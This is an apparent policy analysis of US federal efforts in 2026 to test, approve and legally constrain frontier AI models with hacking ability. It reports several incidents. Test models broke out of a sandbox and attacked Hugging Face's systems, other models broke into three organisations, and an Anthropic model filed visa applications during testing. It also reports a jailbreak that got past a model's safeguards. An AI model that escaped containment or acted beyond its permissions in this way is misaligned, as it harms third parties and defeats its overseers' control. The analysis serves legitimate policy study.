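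Officials have a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If the tasks became public, developers could end up training new models on them, and high scores would then reflect memorized answers. Some tasks may rely on unfixed software flaws or on methods the NSA itself uses. A published threshold could also tempt a developer to keep its model's measured score just below it.

These arguments are much weaker when applied to the framework. The order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not use that word for the framework. Officials could explain how long they keep a model, who may see it, what they may do with it, how they choose partners and whether open models are excluded without revealing any tests. Professional licensing bodies similarly publish the rules of their exams while keeping the questions secret beforehand.

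Secrecy also makes the framework harder to evaluate. Congress and the public cannot tell how many models have gone through the process, whether any crossed the threshold, or whether a developer changed its plans because of it. Even the developers may know only part of this, because the order has the government share assessments with them and with researchers "as appropriate". If a company announced that its new model had been through federal testing, customers could not tell what that meant.

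### The September accord

By September the White House wanted more safety measures from the developers. A breach at the AI company Hugging Face had prompted the new push, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An AI system acted autonomously in the incident, and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over it. Duball also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

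On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls on their models, give the staff responsible for those controls enough authority, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports.

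The accord mainly addresses hacking by a model that goes out of control. The internal controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and to stop it from hacking into systems on its own. The published commitments barely address customers who deliberately use a model to attack a company, and the state laws have a similar gap. The accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The NSA's testers have a different job, and none of the four steps commits a company to submit its models to the NSA.

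Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". He also justified relying on the industry by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". This is a reasonable point about expertise, but the accord itself depends on outside auditors, and the NSA examines models under an executive order. Rugaber and colleagues report that the accord's text includes a statement that it "may make sense" to write the four steps into law eventually.

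### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to oversee the accord and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its three vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary. The task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

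Before it had formally met, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior. It was responding to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the industry. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated".

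On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as one of three subjects. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

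Michael's assignment, which could be the most useful for cybersecurity, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A federal system that took reports of any breach would give officials far more information than the state laws, which generally require a report only after serious harm. But companies would have a much weaker obligation to use it, because the state laws carry fines and the federal request so far does not.

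On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines with them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

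Under this timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This may be an advantage, because a good auditor could help a company avoid vague or untestable standards. But the companies will still write the standards themselves, and six companies could produce six different sets. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on December 31 could take a year to finish without breaking the schedule.

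### Who is bound, and by what

Executive Order 14409 required federal agencies to build the benchmark and design the framework on time, but it doesn't bind developers. A developer may ignore the framework, use it for one model and not the next, or withdraw halfway through. An access agreement between a developer and the government could create obligations, such as a duty to keep the model confidential, but those would come from the agreement.

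The order also gives no one rights that a court would enforce, because Section 5 rules out any such right against the United States, its agencies, its officials "or any other person". A developer could not use the order to demand its model back on day 31, and an infrastructure operator could not sue over the NSA's failure to examine a model that later attacked the operator's systems.

The accord depends on its signatories wanting to protect their reputations and stay on good terms with the White House. These incentives may be strong, since the government is a major customer and can put pressure on companies in many other ways. They are weaker for companies that have not signed and very weak for foreign developers.

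State law could make some of these promises more binding. If a large developer promised in its published safety framework to submit every model with advanced hacking ability to the NSA for testing before release, and then didn't, California's attorney general might be able to seek a penalty.

### How much of an approval process exists

Set against the seven steps of a complete approval process, the federal arrangements are strongest at the beginning.

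| Step | What the federal government has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | A capability threshold for covered frontier models | Exists, but secret; developers choose whether to enter |
| 2. Test | The classified benchmark, plus up to 30 days of access | Exists, but secret |
| 3. Pass standard | None in the order | Missing |
| 4. Decision | A finding on whether a model is covered, and none on whether it may be released | Missing |
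| 5. Conditions on release | Early access for jointly chosen partners | Partial and voluntary; terms unpublished |
| 6. Checks after release | A planned incident reporting system and company-hired auditors | Partial and voluntary; separate from the benchmark |
| 7. Revocation and appeal | None in the order | Missing |

The unpublished framework may cover some of this. For example, developers may have agreed to send the government major updates for retesting. But the framework cannot require models to pass a test or give the government power to block a release, because the order says Section 3 does not authorize either.

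The first two steps are still a considerable achievement. The federal government has tried to measure hacking ability itself instead of relying on training computation as a trigger, and a future regulator could adopt the measure. The regulator would first have to work out how to handle disputes over secret test results, which the voluntary scheme can avoid. A developer has little reason to contest a secret result when the test has no legal consequences, but a company that lost the right to sell its product would want to see the test, check how the examiners ran it and challenge their conclusion.

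The framework's largest gap is that it includes no decision on whether a model may be released. If the NSA found that a model could break into most hospital networks, Section 3 would allow the agency to tell the developer and help choose who gets the model first, but the developer could still put it on sale the following month. The government may have more influence in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That doesn't match the text of Section 3, but officials have restricted particular models, including Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, by other means.

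## Is the government already licensing models in practice?

In the summer of 2026, federal officials helped decide who could use some of the most capable American models. They applied export controls to two Anthropic models, asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, and reportedly began approving the organizations that get early access. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for government consent even though no law requires them to. The White House denies that it approves releases.

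### How companies chose their own users

Until June, developers decided for themselves who could use a model they considered too dangerous for the public. Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, began in April with Claude Mythos Preview. The program's dozen founding partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Anthropic soon added about 40 more organizations and in June widened the program to 150 in more than 15 countries. Members could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak.

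At this stage the government was among those seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos. Some federal agencies wanted to join Glasswing, and the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

Private control had its own problems. Members of a Discord group reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. Anthropic also had commercial ties to some of the organizations it chose, including Amazon, a major investor.

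### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and that officials had not objected.

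On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter placing the two versions under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

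The export controls barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone.

The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested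 could do the same.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion has outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Officials may have had other evidence they did not share. A senior White House official blamed Anthropic's attitude, telling Politico that officials turned to the controls only after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

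The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after going offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

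In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 would stay with approved American organizations. He also announced that "a license is no longer required" to export either model, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The limits on Mythos 5 therefore remained after the legal controls ended. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to readmit the remaining domestic and foreign Glasswing partners.

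### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group because the government had asked for this. In a memo the next day, reported by The Information, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

The preview opened on June 26 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which would not require officials to approve each company. Altman's memo supports Axios' account, and he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff.

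The reported concern was again national security. According to Quartz (2026), Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, drew federal scrutiny partly because of its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

Most customers waited 13 days while the Commerce Department's CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and the company released the model broadly on July 9. OpenAI had accepted the limited preview as the best route to a wide release, but it objected to making the process a long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, including network defenders.

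### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House announcement (2026) describes the program as already collecting and ranking reports of flaws, but does not mention choosing who gets access to AI models.

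On July 17 CNBC reported that the program would have this second role. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under this arrangement, the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists would need government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026), summarizing the same CNBC report, described the administration as "moving to take control", so it is unclear how far the change had gone.

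The unpublished voluntary framework did not clear this up. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that officials did not disclose the list of trusted partners.

Involving officials in choosing partners makes sense because they know more than a software company about threats from foreign governments and have less reason to favor large customers. But if one office approves both lists, an organization that it rejects can no longer try the other developer. Foreign defenders may also be put at a disadvantage, even though a European bank may run the same vulnerable software as an American one. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries in June, but when the government let Mythos 5 return later that month, American institutions got access first.

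### The autumn releases

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Members of its Daybreak Access program got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing because it concluded that the model could reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, including the US government, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*.

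This looks much like the staged release of GPT-5.6, but it is unclear whether officials asked for the delay or approved the early users. The government can test a model without controlling its release. The same uncertainty applies to other models released in the autumn.

The secrecy of the federal framework makes the question hard to settle. If officials had examined Astra for 30 days before OpenAI's partners received it, outsiders would have seen only a later launch. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. Anthropic had promised in June to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, so officials have probably tested its later flagship models. But the promise did not give them the right to block a release.

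### Testing the licensing argument

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that it was really creating an involuntary approval system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the foundation published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, he wrote that events had proved him right. Ball later announced that he was joining OpenAI, which has a great deal at stake (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

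Adam Conner makes a fuller case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. In his account, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so when the government made a request to OpenAI two weeks later, the company knew what could happen if it refused.

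OpenAI might have cooperated even if Anthropic hadn't lost its models. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI was already working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release before that happened. But Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and called the limited preview "bad news", which suggests that the government changed the company's plans.

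Companies may also have reasons to take part besides threats. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government. Taking part also gives the developer a say in choosing the trusted partners. Reddy considers it unlikely, after the events of June, that developers will ignore the framework and make it irrelevant.

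In response to the report of a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

Two facts decide between these accounts: whether a legal rule required permission and, if not, whether the developer waited for it anyway.

| Case | Did a legal rule forbid it without permission? | Did the developer wait for officials? | Result |
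|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | Yes | A real license requirement, imposed after release |
| Wider access to Mythos 5 after June 30 | No | Yes | De facto licensing |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | No | Yes, according to Altman's memo and press reports | De facto licensing |
| Glasswing and Daybreak lists from July | No | Reportedly | De facto licensing of users, if the reports are right |
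| GPT-6 Astra, September | No | Unclear | Not established |

The White House is right that no law required OpenAI to get permission. But its reply does not fit the treatment of Fable, which the commerce secretary said the government had approved. It is also hard to reconcile with an administration official's statement to Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

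Ball and Conner are therefore right about what happened in the summer. But calling it a system goes beyond the evidence, because a system would also apply to the next model, and nobody has shown that it applied to Astra. The government also did not keep any of these models off the market for long. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi summarizes Ball as expecting the White House to refuse by default until it had rules, whereas thezvi expected officials to let the models through after some delay. Both Fable and GPT-5.6 were on general sale within two weeks.

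### What a statutory license would add

A license created by Congress would normally come with published criteria. In June, developers had only an official's remark about models at the level of Mythos. That remark concerned a model's underlying capability, but a reported failure of safeguards prompted the action against Fable. Developers could not tell from this whether to make their next models weaker or their safeguards stronger. Ball wrote that the administration did not seem to know what it would accept. A lack of expertise may have been part of the problem, since he also said that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of this period.

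Anthropic has proposed criteria for judging jailbreaks and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would be scored on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Companies would still be writing the standard for their own products, but a regulator could adopt a similar one and set the pass mark.

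A statute could also set deadlines. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, but the government had no deadline for reconsidering. The Atlantic Council article recommends that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. Under that rule, Anthropic and its customers would have known how long the Fable restriction could last without renewal, although the rule would not have shortened the restriction, which ended after 18 days.

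The public record is poor. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government did not publish the June 12 directive, although it explains many export restrictions in the Federal Register. The front page of Lutnick's June 26 letter on Mythos 5 became public, but the appendix naming the approved institutions did not. For GPT-5.6, most of what is known comes from OpenAI and unnamed sources.

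The lack of a written decision also makes appeals difficult. Anthropic disputed the evidence against Fable but had to negotiate privately with the officials who had acted on it. In OpenAI's case, the White House denied having made a decision at all. A customer left off the GPT-5.6 list would also have found it difficult to appeal.

Equal treatment is the hardest to judge. The export controls applied only to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Officials did not restrict other models that could reproduce the Amazon findings. But the government also slowed OpenAI's next model, which makes a simple grudge against Anthropic less likely. Conner worries about hypothetical cases in which a president approves one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or gives one political party early access before an election. Published rules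 would make such favoritism easier to detect.

### The case for acting informally

The main advantage of informal action is speed. Officials heard from Amazon on a Thursday evening, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. the next day. Congress had not passed a law for such cases, so the alternative in June was to leave the model available while officials investigated. If the jailbreak had given criminals the full abilities of Mythos, even a few days' delay could have been very harmful. The request to OpenAI also worked quickly and, without a legal order, gave the government 13 more days for testing before the general release.

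Speed was less useful in the Fable case because the decision was probably wrong. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and the behavior that prompted the recall was available from weaker models. Shutting Fable down took about a day, but restoring it took almost three weeks. A letter like this also could not have recalled an open-weight model.

A statute could also let the government act quickly. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Under the Atlantic Council proposal, officials could order an emergency suspension after writing a finding of broad, ongoing harm, which Congress would receive within 48 hours. Writing such a finding on June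 12 might have taken officials a few hours, and they had already spent most of that day in talks with Anthropic.

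## Does any federal agency have the legal power to require a license?

As of early December 2026, no federal agency has clear legal power to require developers to get a license before they release a model in the United States, though several agencies can control part of what a developer does. The Commerce Department came closest in June, when it used its power over exports against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, but that power concerns foreigners and may not cover online access.

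### Why an executive order is not enough

A president can direct federal agencies, but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on private companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit without statutory authority. The president therefore gave up very little power by including the order's disclaimer about licensing.

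A broadly worded statute might not be enough either. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to a licensing scheme for AI, an industry that attracted over $100 billion of private investment in 2024. Courts have traditionally given presidents more room in foreign affairs, so the outcome of a challenge to an export control would be harder to predict.

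Existing regulators have authority over particular uses of AI. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it in medical devices, but neither can stop the release of a general-purpose model on the grounds that it is good at hacking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but has no power to enforce them.

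The laws that officials might turn to differ a good deal in what they could support.

| Law | Testing | Certification | Release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Possibly, as a condition of an export license | Possibly, on the same basis | Foreign users only, and disputed for online access |
| Defense Production Act | Reports of test results, probably; ordering tests, doubtful | No clear power | No clear power |
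| Emergency economic powers | Only as a condition of a foreign transaction | Same | Some foreign transactions |
| Procurement law | Yes, for models the government buys | Yes, for the same models | No |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No | No | No; it punishes break-ins |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Possibly, in an order after a violation | Possibly, in the same way | No general power in advance |

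### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, require licenses for sensitive exports. Commerce can add a type of item to its public control list. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed letter", that a particular export now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment.

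Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security, the June letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to people from everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That power fits an advanced hacking model better, but still requires an export. The head of Commerce's export bureau, BIS, later told a House committee that the action had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

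Officials could be trying to control the model's weights, its outputs, or any access to the running model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

A model's weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. According to its Federal Register summary, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, so it did not cover open-weight models.

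Commerce announced only that it would stop enforcing this rule, though many accounts, including the Harvard essay, say the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect on May 12, 2026, a month before the letter to Anthropic. Commerce formally repealed the rule later, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. Commerce could presumably write a new control on model weights, since the 2018 act remains in force.

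An export control on model weights would help against a company that planned to send a copy of its model abroad. It would do little about ordinary customers, who send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein warns that it could also shut out a lab's own foreign researchers, including some needed to fix the problem.

The second possibility is to control dangerous outputs. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and they already cover some intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement. A working attack program written by a model might therefore be covered. But the June letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign access on this theory, Commerce would have to show that the developer's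 safeguards could not reliably block those outputs.

The dispute over Fable was mainly about access. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Tech Policy Press notes that, if access to a model counts as a release, an export can occur while the model and the user are both in the United States.

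It is doubtful that access counts. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce's best counterargument is that a user can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The distillation argument is stronger for a rival laboratory making millions of queries than for a Canadian law firm using the model at work.

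In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein writes that the House thought this was necessary because export law had not traditionally covered online software. He still considers the legal framework behind the June letter plausible on its face, and War on the Rocks calls the question unsettled. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

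In November, Commerce found a way to control remote access to computing power without settling this question. The interim rule it announced on advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026) requires a license for chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The license applies to a physical chip, which is much easier to treat as an export. The same approach would not work for a finished model running on American servers.

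Even on the broadest reading, export law leaves American customers free to use a model. The June letter became a complete recall only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect that information, as HSF Kramer (2026) notes. If Anthropic can sort them next time, a similar letter would leave the model on sale to Americans, including criminals.

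Commerce could still use its power over export licenses to get some models tested. It could ask for a test of a model's hacking ability before granting a license, and few developers would want to give up their foreign customers by refusing. But the license would have to concern a real export, so a developer that sold only to Americans could decline the test.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the president secure supplies for national defense. President Biden used it in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report on how they trained the models, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests found. These included tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports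 quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

This was a reporting duty, so a developer could report an alarming result and release the model anyway. The act allows "compulsory information collection", which gave the duty a reasonable legal basis. Critics argued that Congress meant the act for supplying defense needs, not for setting AI safety policy. Nobody challenged the order in court while it was in force, so no judge ruled on the dispute.

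The case for using the act to block a release is much weaker. The act lets the president put defense contracts ahead of others and allocate scarce materials. Mark and Scher accept that a generous reading might let officials tell cloud companies to serve vetted customers first or turn away unvetted ones. But model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. A release ban would also keep goods from other people rather than obtain them for the government, which is the act's purpose. Mark and Scher conclude that the litigation risk is too high for a licensing scheme to depend on the act.

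### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block many kinds of transactions with foreigners. It may apply more readily to online access to a model than export law does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, so officials would not need to show that a customer had received the model itself. The Treasury could probably use the act to stop a named foreign hacking group from buying access.

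The Berman Amendment would be an obstacle to a general restriction on foreign access, because it prevents the president from using the act against "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argues in its complaint that Fable and its outputs fall into this category. An AI model looks quite like informational material when it answers questions in prose, but much less so when it acts as an agent inside someone's network. No court seems to have made that distinction.

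Officials might instead rely on an existing emergency order, Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign threats to American communications technology. According to the Harvard essay, the order is a poor fit because it mainly targets imports. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. As with export controls, a sale from an American developer to an American customer would normally not be covered.

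### Buying power

The government has more freedom as a customer. An agency could refuse to buy any model that had not passed a specified hacking test, or require a certificate from an approved laboratory. Such a rule would come closer to a certification program than anything else the executive branch could do without a new law. Its effect beyond government purchases would depend on how many other buyers copied it.

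So far the administration has mostly used its buying power to remove limits on AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

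Two federal courts have since ruled on the limits of this power. In late August a district judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found no support for such sweeping penalties in the Constitution or in the statute the government had invoked, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). On September 25, in a separate, narrower case, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems under a 2018 law on procurement security. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) calls the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

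Together, the rulings suggest that an agency can keep a model out of its own systems, and out of contractors' work on them, if it has a documented security reason. Its legal position is much weaker when it uses contracts to punish a company for its opinions. A hacking test that applied equally to every supplier should be fairly safe from this objection, but a developer whose model failed could still sell it to everyone else.

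### Punishment after an attack

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information, or to knowingly send code that intentionally causes damage. The act clearly covers a criminal who tells a model to break into a bank, and Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI this way. The act does not require anyone to test a model, and it does not make selling a capable model a crime in itself.

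The harder case is an AI agent that breaks in without being told to, as happened at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards turned down. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models were supposed to have no internet connection except one link through outside software. They found a flaw in that software, reached the internet, and two days later broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in the attack. Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but had set up the test environment incorrectly.

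The British law firm Mishcon de Reya says a person who did what OpenAI's models did would probably have broken the law. But liability depends on a person's state of mind. OpenAI's staff wanted the models to hack something, though not Hugging Face, and Anthropic's staff apparently believed their models could not reach a real target. No court has decided how to judge intent in such a case.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company might be liable under a provision on recklessness if it deliberately removes safeguards from a powerful hacking model and leaves the model a path to the internet. This describes OpenAI's test better than Anthropic's mistake. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then "recklessly causes damage". The recklessness concerns the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company intended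 the access.

The best precedent for prosecutors is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers. Morris did not direct each copy and had not meant to cause so much damage, but he did release a program designed to enter other people's computers. A developer that believed its model was confined to a test network could say that it intended no outside access. The case would be more useful against a company that knowingly let a model operate freely on the internet.

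Victims can also sue under the act. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. As in *Morris*, the carmaker meant to reach the system. But the act bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so it would be difficult to sue a developer just for building a model with poor safeguards. Victims may have a better chance under state negligence law.

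Lawmakers disagree about whether this gap needs a new law. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that, at a House hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before adding others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, traced the incidents to human decisions about test environments and supervision, and said the law can hold operators to a standard of reasonable care. People did make the important choices, but the main federal hacking statute mostly requires intent, so it mostly does not cover carelessness. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the statute to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack.

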